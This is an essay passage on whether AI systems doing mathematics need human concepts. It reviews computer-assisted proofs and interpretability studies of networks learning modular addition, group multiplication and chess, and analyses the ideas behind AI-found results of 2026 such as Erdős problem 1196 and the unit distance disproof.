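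People also supplied the main ideas for the proof of the four colour theorem. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken proved that this map would have to contain at least one of 1,482 configurations. For each configuration, a computer checked that we could replace it with something smaller and use a four-colouring of the resulting map to find one for the original. The resulting map has a four-colouring because it is smaller than the smallest map that needs five colours, so the original has one too, which is a contradiction. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer check every step of a version of the proof. By 2025 nobody had published an accepted proof that avoids the long list of cases.

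The proof with the fewest ideas for its size is probably the one in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, by Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016). They wanted to know whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour that many numbers, too many to try, so they turned the problem into a Boolean formula, split it into a million cases, and ran 800 processor cores for about two days. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a later check by a formally verified program, which used a more detailed, 389-terabyte version of the proof.

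Even this search depended on lemmas. Whenever the program reached a contradiction, it recorded a combination of colours that had caused it and did not try that combination again. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and can explain only the last step. Once we fix the colour of one number, every successful colouring up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so neither colour is left for it. The search is the only known reason why those four numbers must have those colours. Heule and colleagues asked whether a readable proof exists, and none was known by 2025.

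If we replace a² + b² = c² with a + b = c, there is a short proof for any number of colours. Issai Schur first proved this result in 1916. We number a large set of points 1, 2, 3 and so on, and join every two points with a line in the colour of the difference between their numbers. By a general theorem of Frank Ramsey, if there are enough points, some three of them are joined by lines of the same colour. If these points are numbered i, j and k in increasing order, then j − i, k − j and k − i all have the same colour, and the first two add up to the third.

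This argument covers every number of colours, whereas the 200-terabyte proof covers only two. Heule and colleagues conjecture that colouring also eventually fails in the version with squares, for every number of colours. But they think it conceivable that each number of colours has only a proof like theirs, and that these proofs grow so quickly that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the general statement. If so, more computing power might settle a few more cases, but no concept would let anyone settle them all from those axioms.

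## What networks learn without human mathematics

Even if every strong solver needs concepts, it may not need human ones. Language models provide little evidence about this because they are trained on human textbooks. But researchers can train a small neural network from scratch using only correct answers, and then look inside it. Such a network is a chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually until the outputs match the answers.

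### Adding on a circle

The best-studied task is addition modulo a prime, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by the prime. Modulo 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. Each number was a bare label, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network soon memorised its training sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it started to get nearly all the unseen sums right too.

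When Nanda and colleagues took the weights apart, they found that the network had arranged the numbers around a circle and turned addition into rotation. We can follow the method by hand modulo 5, where each step around the circle is 72°. The number 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the point:

3 → (−0.81, −0.59)

4 → (0.31, −0.95)

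It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The first gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which represents the number 2. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its point and this one. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

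With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are about 3° apart, and the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. The network separates them more clearly by using several circles with steps of different sizes. Modulo 5, a second circle could have steps of 144°. The right answer again scores 1, but the answers 1 and 3 now score −0.81, and 0 and 4 score 0.31. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five of the 56 possible circles.

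Mathematicians have broken functions into waves like these since Joseph Fourier's work in the early nineteenth century. We can write any list of 113 numbers as a sum of such waves, so the description alone proves little. But five waves were enough for this network, and that does need explaining. Removing those five reduced the network to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

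The network's training data contained no cosines, so it can't have copied the method. But people chose the task and a training method that penalises large weights. Without some pressure of this kind, the network only memorised.

### One algorithm or two

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small design change seemed to produce a different method. The identities above require multiplication, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism, the part that sets how much weight each input gets. Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights constant and trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 59. It also put the numbers on circles, but it used the midpoint between the two inputs.

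Modulo 5, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction of 252°. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 72°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is the point 1 itself, at 72° on the rim. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 therefore lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza. They called the rotation method the Clock.

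The Pizza method works poorly on pairs nearly opposite each other, because their midpoints fall close to the centre, where all the lines meet. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Extra circles help, since a pair nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. In one network, accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three. Some networks used both methods at once, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

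McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two algorithms, which networks had apparently learned from the same data, are versions of a single method that approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, the networks' apparent differences are weaker evidence against convergence than they seemed. To see how the theorem works, suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. A prime like 59 has no smaller divisors to use this way. But each neuron (one of the network's simple units) can respond to a set of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and a few such sets from different circles overlap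 only at the right answer.

This description implies that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for networks of several designs and for moduli of very different sizes. Because the prediction could have failed, the result partly answers the worry that a sufficiently abstract description will fit any two algorithms. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller divisors, the networks tended to use circles that gave exact remainders.

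The same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, then questioned whether the Clock exists at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), they examined whole clusters of neurons together, including those in the networks Zhong and colleagues published. In the supposed Clock network they found the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock, as originally described, could work but doesn't arise naturally in training. Design still had some effect, as a network designed to receive its two inputs side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps a separate circle for each input. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

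These networks share the concept of the circle but use it in different ways. The circle also appears in a very different kind of system. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator, which had to do its sums with pictures, also learned wave-like features and combined them using the trigonometric identities. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) explains the circle by arguing that a network that has learned that order and grouping don't affect a sum must arrange the numbers in a closed curve equivalent to a circle. But the derivation starts by placing the numbers on a continuous loop, so it assumes part of what needs explaining.

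### Multiplying permutations

Addition modulo a prime is one of the simplest groups. A harder example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters. Two teams trained the same kind of network on this group and reached opposite conclusions about what the network had learned.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network used representation theory, which Georg Frobenius and others developed from the 1890s. A representation replaces each element of a group with a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. An irreducible representation is one that we can't split into smaller ones. For addition modulo a prime, the irreducible representations are rotations, so each of the circles above is one. For rearrangements,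 one irreducible representation assigns +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of swaps is even or odd, and another uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the network they studied most closely, these two accounted for 85% of the variation in the outputs. They trained further networks on seven groups and concluded that they all used the same general method. Which representations a network learned, and how many, depended on its random starting weights.

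Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found that the networks used something like a series of yes-or-no tests. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the +1 and −1. Suppose we want to know whether two rearrangements, done in turn, move an object from place 1 to place 5. We compare the place where the first sends the object with the place from which the second takes an object to place 5. If they match, the answer is yes. A neuron can make this comparison by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting one value from the other, so that a match gives zero.

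The rearrangements that pass such a test form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the full one. Twenty-five tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects. In 228 networks trained on five or six objects, over 99% of the neurons sorted the rearrangements by cosets to some degree. These neurons ignore negative results, so they miss half of the mismatches. According to the theory, changing the neurons after training to treat negative results as positive should improve the network's performance. Stander and colleagues made this change, and performance improved.

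Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that each team had seen part of the same structure. The matrices move a small set of points onto one another. For rearrangements of four objects, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. The matrices form a representation, and the rearrangements that leave a given corner in place form a smaller group, which has its own cosets. Wu and colleagues found both the representation and the cosets in every network they examined.

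Their account also explains why networks trained on five objects learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs 5 points, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons. The mathematical group determined which representations were available, and the networks seem to have learned some of them more often because they required fewer neurons.

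Wu and colleagues tested their explanation unusually strictly, by turning it into a proof that a given network answers correctly. For 45 of 100 networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time it takes to try every case. For roughly half of the networks, it gave no guarantee, and many of these turned out to deviate from the explanation. So even for a table of 120 elements, and with access to every weight, the researchers could fully account for only about half of the networks they had trained.

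The newest result, from *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a proof that for any finite group, from almost any random starting weights, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation together with its mirror image. In groups where the order of multiplication makes no difference, each neuron settles on the representation that was strongest in it at the start. The proof covers an idealised two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs and which is trained on the whole multiplication table, so it doesn't explain how networks get unseen cases right. It is still a proof of convergence, which John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis lacked, though only for one type of learner and task.

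Frobenius and these networks had nothing in common except the groups themselves. It would be hard to find a clearer case of a subject forcing a structure on its learners. But none of the networks learned the general concept of a group, because each learned a single multiplication table and didn't need a definition that covers many. They also never had to prove anything, set a sub-goal or choose a problem. The researchers looked for circles, matrices and cosets because human algebra already had them, so the parts of the networks they haven't explained could include a structure with no human name.

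### What AlphaZero knew about chess

Chess is a much richer task. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of the game, and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated whether it had still learned human chess concepts, such as having both bishops, being in check, or being ahead in material (the total value of the pieces).

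They used a probe, a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. They fitted it to predict a concept on up to 100,000 positions, then tested it on new ones. If a probe works on the trained network but fails on an untrained one and on the raw board, training must have made the concept easier to read. Many concepts passed this test. Most became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps and appeared in the first half of the network's layers.

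As AlphaZero grew stronger still, it agreed less with some human concepts. The probes first got better and then worse at predicting how Stockfish 8, a conventional, human-programmed chess engine, scores threats. AlphaZero may have developed a better notion of a threat than Stockfish's programmers had, or it may have stored the same notion in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Its opening play also developed differently from that of humans over history. It began with different openings and tried a wider range of moves.

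These probes could only find concepts that somebody had thought to list, and the positions came from human games. A concept may also be readable in a network that does not use it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for concepts without specifying them in advance. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues searched for a direction in the network's internal activity that scored higher throughout the preferred continuation than along the rejected ones. They looked for the direction that did this with as few neurons as possible and treated it as a candidate concept.

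They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI system improved faster at similar positions after seeing examples of it. To judge whether it was new, they compared AlphaZero's internal activity on its own games with its activity on grandmasters' games, and looked for concepts that used something present only in the activity from its own games.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece there and press the attack, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and lets Black regroup, but no other plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught the concepts through examples.

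Their pupils were four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The players tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that all four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. The sample was small, and some of the gain may have come from practice, but the players' comments suggest that they understood the plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the principles people normally teach, so AlphaZero differed from the grandmasters more in when it applied each idea than in the basic ideas themselves.

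This is good evidence that a machine can go beyond human knowledge and still be understood. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is both new to humans and understandable, because the filter removed any concept that was hard to teach. Mathematics is also stricter than chess. A chess concept only has to help more often than it hurts, while a mathematical definition has to support proofs with no exceptions. And AlphaZero always had a clear objective, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

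### Programs that look for concepts

Mathematical research has no final score like this, so a program that invents concepts needs another way to decide which are worth keeping. In 1976 Douglas Lenat of Stanford University described a program called AM, which started with 115 basic concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for modifying concepts and judging how interesting they were. It defined numbers, multiplication and divisors. One rule was to look at extreme cases of any new function, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, the primes. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, though it couldn't prove anything.

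Lenat already knew where arithmetic leads when he wrote the rules that took AM to the whole numbers and the primes, so human knowledge may have guided the program even though it had no arithmetic to copy. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that AM didn't work quite as Lenat had described, and that some of its rules seemed tailored to particular discoveries. In the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed its success partly to Lisp, the language of the short programs that AM altered to make new concepts. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small random change often produces something meaningful. Once AM had moved beyond elementary arithmetic, most of its changes produced nothing of value. Its discoveries therefore reflect its rules and notation as much as the nature of numbers.

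Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, is a small example of convergence. It proposed the concept of numbers that are divisible by how many divisors they have, such as 12, which has six. Colton thought the concept was new, but later learned that two mathematicians had defined it in 1990. HR worked with rules that a person had written, so the coincidence mainly shows that short definitions are easy to find more than once.

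Later programs learn more of their judgement for themselves. Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, starts from axioms alone, with no human proofs. It generates conjectures, tries to prove them, and learns to favour those that are difficult but within its reach. This training made it better at proving theorems, including some written by people. Of these systems, it is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero, but it can't add to the definitions it is given, so its results don't show which ones it would choose.

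In 2025 George Tsoukalas and colleagues addressed the problem of definitions with FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define concepts, state conjectures and try to prove them. A language model writes formulas for how interesting a concept is, and an evolutionary process keeps and recombines the formulas that work best. These formulas worked better than fixed, hand-written measures for rediscovering elementary number theory and facts about finite fields. The language model was trained on human mathematics, so the formulas aren't independent of human taste. The test isn't independent either, because it rewards a program only for finding concepts that people already have, not for finding useful new ones.

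## Which ideas AI used in the results of 2026

A model that solves an open problem can't have copied the answer, but everything else in its proof may come from existing work. So for the best-known results of 2026, we can ask whether the statement, the concepts, the proof strategy and the writing were familiar. The answers are clearest for two problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, because experts analyzed both proofs in detail within weeks.

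### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers above 1 is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 4, 6 and 9. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a, using natural logarithms. He proved in 1935 that this sum can't exceed a fixed limit. In 2022 Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved that the primes have the largest sum, about 1.64. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the limit falls towards 1 for sets that contain only large numbers. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave this conjecture to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026 and got a proof from a single prompt.

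Earlier work had built on Erdős's 1935 argument, which gives each member of the set a share of all whole numbers. Repeatedly dividing a number by its largest prime factor produces a path, such as 60, 12, 4, 2, 1. If the path includes a member a, the number belongs to a's share. Each number on a path divides all the earlier ones, so no path can include two members of a primitive set, and the shares don't overlap. In the set {4, 6, 9}, for example, the share of 4 is all its multiples, which are 1/4 of all numbers. The shares of 6 and 9 are their products with odd numbers, which are 1/12 and 1/18 of all numbers.

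The shares can't add up to more than 1. When a is large, its share is at least about 0.56/(a log a), so Erdős's sum is at most 1/0.56, or about 1.78. Lichtman had reduced this bound to 1.40 by also tracking the second-largest prime factor. He wanted to include more factors, but that led to a difficult optimisation problem in many dimensions.

In the model's proof, the path is random. Its probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function Λ, which number theorists have known since the nineteenth century. Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding up Λ(q) over all the divisors q of n gives log n, which is a way of writing the unique factorisation of n. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Dividing each term by log 12 gives the probability that the path divides 12 by that divisor, so the path goes from 12 to 6 with probability 28%,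 to 4 with 44% and to 3 with 28%.

We can picture the rest of the proof as water running down these paths, with 1/(n log n) units passing through each number n. In *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) show that the water arriving at n from its multiples almost exactly matches the water leaving it. If every member of a primitive set is at least x, all the water that passes through the members later drops below x, and the total amount of water dropping below x is about 1 unit. Since no water passes through two members, the amounts passing through the members add up to at most about 1, as the conjecture says.

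Both the older approach and the new proof involve probability, so it is confusing that Physics World describes the older one as the approach based on probability. The older paths depend only on the largest prime factor at each step, while the new proof uses random paths in which every prime factor has a chance of being chosen.

Lichtman called the model's argument "a Book Proof" because it is so compact and elegant. The name refers to the Book in which, as Erdős liked to say, God keeps the most elegant proof of each theorem. The approach was new and surprising, although the statement and the concepts were familiar. In 1966 David Lubell had used random paths to limit how many subsets of a set we can choose if none may contain another. Terence Tao told Scientific American that the people who worked on the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model's raw output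 was badly written, and Lichtman said that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant.

### Turning the proof into a method

Tao writes on his blog What's new, in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), that random paths of this kind are a very natural tool in retrospect, although nobody had used them explicitly on primitive sets. He and his co-authors named the paths von Mangoldt chains and developed a general theory of them. They used it to find a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes and to settle several more conjectures. One of these, also from 1966, is that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains an infinite sequence with many terms in which each number divides the next. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer another of Erdős's questions. Other mathematicians have extended the results to polynomials and permutations.

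By the standard of reuse, the von Mangoldt chain is a small general object. AI and people share the credit for it. Alexeev and colleagues say that autonomous runs of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of problem 1196 and of the conjecture about infinite sequences. People contributed the chain and two key inequalities for the new proof of Lichtman's theorem, and they wrote the general framework. The chains don't seem to work for a similar question Erdős asked about sets of real numbers, where an approximate version of divisibility replaces the exact one.

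We also have some evidence about how easily a model finds this proof. Arb Research, a consultancy, ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times and asked it not to search the internet. Eight runs produced claimed proofs, each in about 40 to 70 minutes, according to the discussion on *Erdős Problem #1196*, a page of the website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks these problems. Almost all of these proofs built a random chain, but none highlighted the von Mangoldt version. Several assigned each prime factor a random time and removed the factor at that time, which produces the same chain in a different form.

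So the idea of a random chain was not a fluke for this model, but the ten runs were not independent, because they all shared the same training, including any of Lubell's work in the training data.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking a grid until a length that occurs in many directions became the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, each point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and we can swap the two coordinates or change their signs. Some larger numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways, but using them requires a larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that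 for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models had disproved this. There is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for arbitrarily large n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

The 16 neighbours come from factorisation. In the system of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1, we can split 5 into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). To get a number of length √65, we multiply one factor of 5 by one factor of 13. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Every further prime of this kind adds another choice but also increases the lengths. The model instead used larger number systems, in which one ordinary prime splits into many factors, giving many choices at once.

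Nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version that uses the prime 101. It runs as follows:

- Take a sequence of number systems in which 101 splits into f pairs of mirror-image prime ideals, with f growing without limit. For each pair, share out k factors between the ideal and its mirror image, which we can do in k + 1 ways. That makes (k + 1)^f combinations.
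- Sort the resulting ideals into classes, where two ideals are in the same class if multiplying one by a number gives the other. The system a + b√−5 has two classes, for example. Dividing the multiplying number by its mirror image gives a number of length exactly 1. If there are far more ideals than classes, there must be many numbers of length 1.
- Choose systems in which the number of classes grows no faster than a fixed number to the power f. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to find endless towers of such systems. Then a large enough k guarantees that the ideals far outnumber the classes.
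- Each number in the system has f complex coordinates, and the numbers of length 1 have length 1 in every coordinate. Take the points in a large bounded region of this f-dimensional space and keep one coordinate of each. The result is a set of points in the plane, many pairs of which are one unit apart.

The model applied Richard Dedekind's concept of ideals to a problem about dots on a sheet of paper, though its training data had covered the concept.

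The other ingredients were also familiar to specialists. Coding theorists had built codes from the same towers, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted ideals into classes for a similar purpose. Alon and colleagues say that people had also counted numbers of length 1 before, but in one fixed system. The new idea was to let the systems grow. Most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to try this. The model's published reasoning includes the observation that algebraic arrangements of points might need enormous systems, the question of whether this could be a source of counterexamples, and then the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look."

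People improved the proof almost at once. The model had used many ordinary primes and a more awkward kind of tower, and Will Sawin of Princeton University noticed that a single prime was enough. The simplified proof gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin soon raised it to 0.014. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes him describing the gain as about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. By the end of May, another paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), had examined the exact size of the gain.

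Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about discrete geometry and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed them that deep number theory is more useful for such questions than they had suspected. It is a good example of what David Bessis calls the Overhang, because the ideas it combined came from different fields.

### The Jacobian conjecture and the August results

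In July a counterexample found by AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that move every point according to polynomial formulas. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map magnifies small regions around each point, and for the first map the determinant is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

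A counterexample is a map whose determinant is constant but which sends two different points to the same place. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check both properties. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) says that the hard part was finding the example among so many possibilities, and that the AI seems to have combined learned intuition with extensive searching. The statement uses human concepts, and checking the example takes only polynomials and determinants. But the formula doesn't explain why anyone should have looked there, so people can read the result easily and still learn little from it.

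In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist at the University of Cambridge and the Collège de France, discusses two of them on his blog.

One result is about colouring lines. Suppose we join every two points in a set with a line in one of k colours, and want the largest set in which no three points form a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, the largest set has five points. We can arrange them in a pentagon and colour the sides red and the diagonals blue, but six points always contain such a triangle. OpenAI proved that the size of the largest set grows faster than any exponential function of k.

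Gowers had worked on a different form of the same problem long before. He asked how few triangle-free networks can cover all the lines between n points. Repeatedly splitting the points into halves takes about log₂ n networks. Splitting them into fifths and using the pentagon takes 2 log₅ n, which covers 625 points with 8 networks instead of 10. To do fundamentally better, he looked for sparser, more complicated networks. In this case, a person had already chosen the direction in which the model found the answer.

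In the other result, the model gave the first example of a group that is not sofic. Roughly, a group is sofic if we can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table by rearranging a finite set of points, with as few errors as we like. The whole numbers under addition are sofic, because we can imitate adding 1 by moving one step around a very large circle. Groups and soficity are both human concepts, but no one had known whether every group is sofic. Judging from talks he had attended, Gowers calls this one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. He also says that mathematicians had already published several proposals for constructing an exception.

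### Why examples might suit language models

These results prompted Gowers (2026) to ask, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, why nearly all of the most famous problems solved by language models had required examples or counterexamples. He wrote the post in August and expected it to become outdated quickly.

He argues that logical form can't be the reason. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. We can state this as the existence of a number N beyond which the claim holds, but no one would call N an example, because the hard part is finding the primes. Ordinary proofs also involve searching for things, such as an intermediate property that follows from what we know and implies what we want to prove, so a model that was good at existence statements in general would be good at nearly everything.

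His own explanation starts from two strengths of language models. They know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to try many things that fail. These strengths suit some ways of finding an example, such as testing all the standard examples, picking one at random, or building one step by step so that it meets each requirement in turn. Other ways require a sense of whether we are getting closer. For instance, we might leave the object unspecified, start proving that it works, and use the proof to work out which properties it must have. Or we might try to prove that no such object exists and study where the attempt fails.

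Gowers called this sense a "nose" for progress and thought models had less of it than good mathematicians. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often said it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after five such reductions there had been no real progress. He suggested that models may have little incentive to develop a nose because they can manage by searching. Asvin G. made a similar argument about concepts.

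The record of problem 1196 supports this account only in part. The published summary of the model's reasoning is chaotic and never mentions the von Mangoldt function. The model tries random chains, drops them, looks for counterexamples and returns to chains. One participant in the discussion on Bloom's website wondered whether it had just tried things until something worked, but a lucky accident would not have recurred in eight runs out of ten. Either the problem was easier than people thought, or the model is fairly good at sensing what will work on problems of this type.

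### Gowers's sign of wider ability

Gowers also says he would be convinced that models had caught up if they found proofs by new and surprising methods that come to seem natural in hindsight and are hard to find by accident. His example is the cap-set problem, which generalises the card game SET. Each card in the game has four features with three options each, which makes 81 cards. The problem is to find how many cards we can lay out without three of them forming a winning set when each card has n features and there are 3ⁿ cards in total. For decades the best upper bounds were only slightly below 3ⁿ. In 2016 a very short argument using polynomials lowered the bound to about 2.76ⁿ, and mathematicians rushed to find out what else the method could do.

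The proof of problem 1196 had already met much of this standard in April. It surprised the specialists, it now seems natural, and a burst of further results followed. It is less impressive as a proof that is hard to find by accident, because the same model found it repeatedly.

A stronger candidate came two months after the post, in October, when OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. In a unique game, we try to give each of many variables a value from a fixed list. Each rule links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. A rule might be that y is 3 more than x, modulo 7. If it is possible to satisfy every rule, the game is easy, because we can guess one value and work out the others. But Khot conjectured that, with a long enough list of values, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which we can satisfy almost all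 the rules from one in which we can satisfy almost none, which means there is probably no fast method.

The result has practical consequences, for example for the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of these links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

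Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Proving a problem NP-hard normally requires a recipe that turns every case of some known hard problem into a case of the new one. A new construction here would be such a recipe, or part of one. It is an example in the logical sense, as we would expect from Gowers's argument, but this time it proves a general theorem that many people had tried to prove.

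OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, where every definition unfolds into basic ones, so we can state the construction in existing terms if we allow enough space. This doesn't rule out an alien framework, because the same is true of anything in Lean, however strange. Moshkovitz's remark is better evidence, since it shows that an expert had understood enough within weeks to say what was new. This suggests that the construction is more like a human invention than an alien one, although it may be too early to say whether it will come to seem natural.

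Gowers's test relies on "hindsight", because a method can seem natural only after people have understood it. A proof that nobody can follow, as was true at first of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, therefore fails the test however good its ideas are, and an alien framework would fail permanently. The test works well for identifying machines that do mathematics as well as the best people, but it would miss a machine whose mathematics was better but incomprehensible.

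### Borrowing ideas and defining objects

In the two most closely examined cases, the models borrowed established concepts from another area and combined them in a new way. Schneier on Security sorts most AI advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, neither of which requires a new general object. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) likewise wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. The same month, Bloom told Physics World that he knew of nothing interesting AI had done in category theory, a very abstract field where much of the work is finding the right definitions.

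This fits the view that AI inherits human concepts. The main exceptions so far are the von Mangoldt chain, whose definition takes one line, and the construction in the Unique Games proof. The chain also shows that borrowing a concept can be hard to distinguish from defining a new one, since all its parts are old but mathematicians now use the combination as an object in its own right. Dedekind's ideals were likewise new objects made from numbers that mathematicians already knew.

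However, famous successes are a selected sample. People have run models thousands of times on Erdős's problems alone, and we mostly hear about the runs that worked. Companies also choose problems with clear statements and well-known names, and people have already put those problems into human terms. Nobody has asked a model for a useful definition and tracked over ten years whether mathematicians adopted it.

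There is a further selection effect toward familiar ideas. Someone has to understand a proof to say where its ideas came from, and a proof made of familiar parts is much easier to understand. Experts could explain the unit distance proof almost immediately because the towers and ideals in it were already in textbooks. A proof built on unfamiliar definitions would take longer to understand, and until then it would be left out of any account of what AI's ideas are like.

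The task also affects which concepts a model defines. Tao and his colleagues named the von Mangoldt chain because they wanted to prove more theorems with it, whereas the model only had to prove one. A model with the same aim as theirs might also have had reason to define the chain.

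## Whether independent solvers reach the same ideas

We can learn more about whether a problem required certain ideas from two separate solutions than from one, if we know what the solvers had in common.

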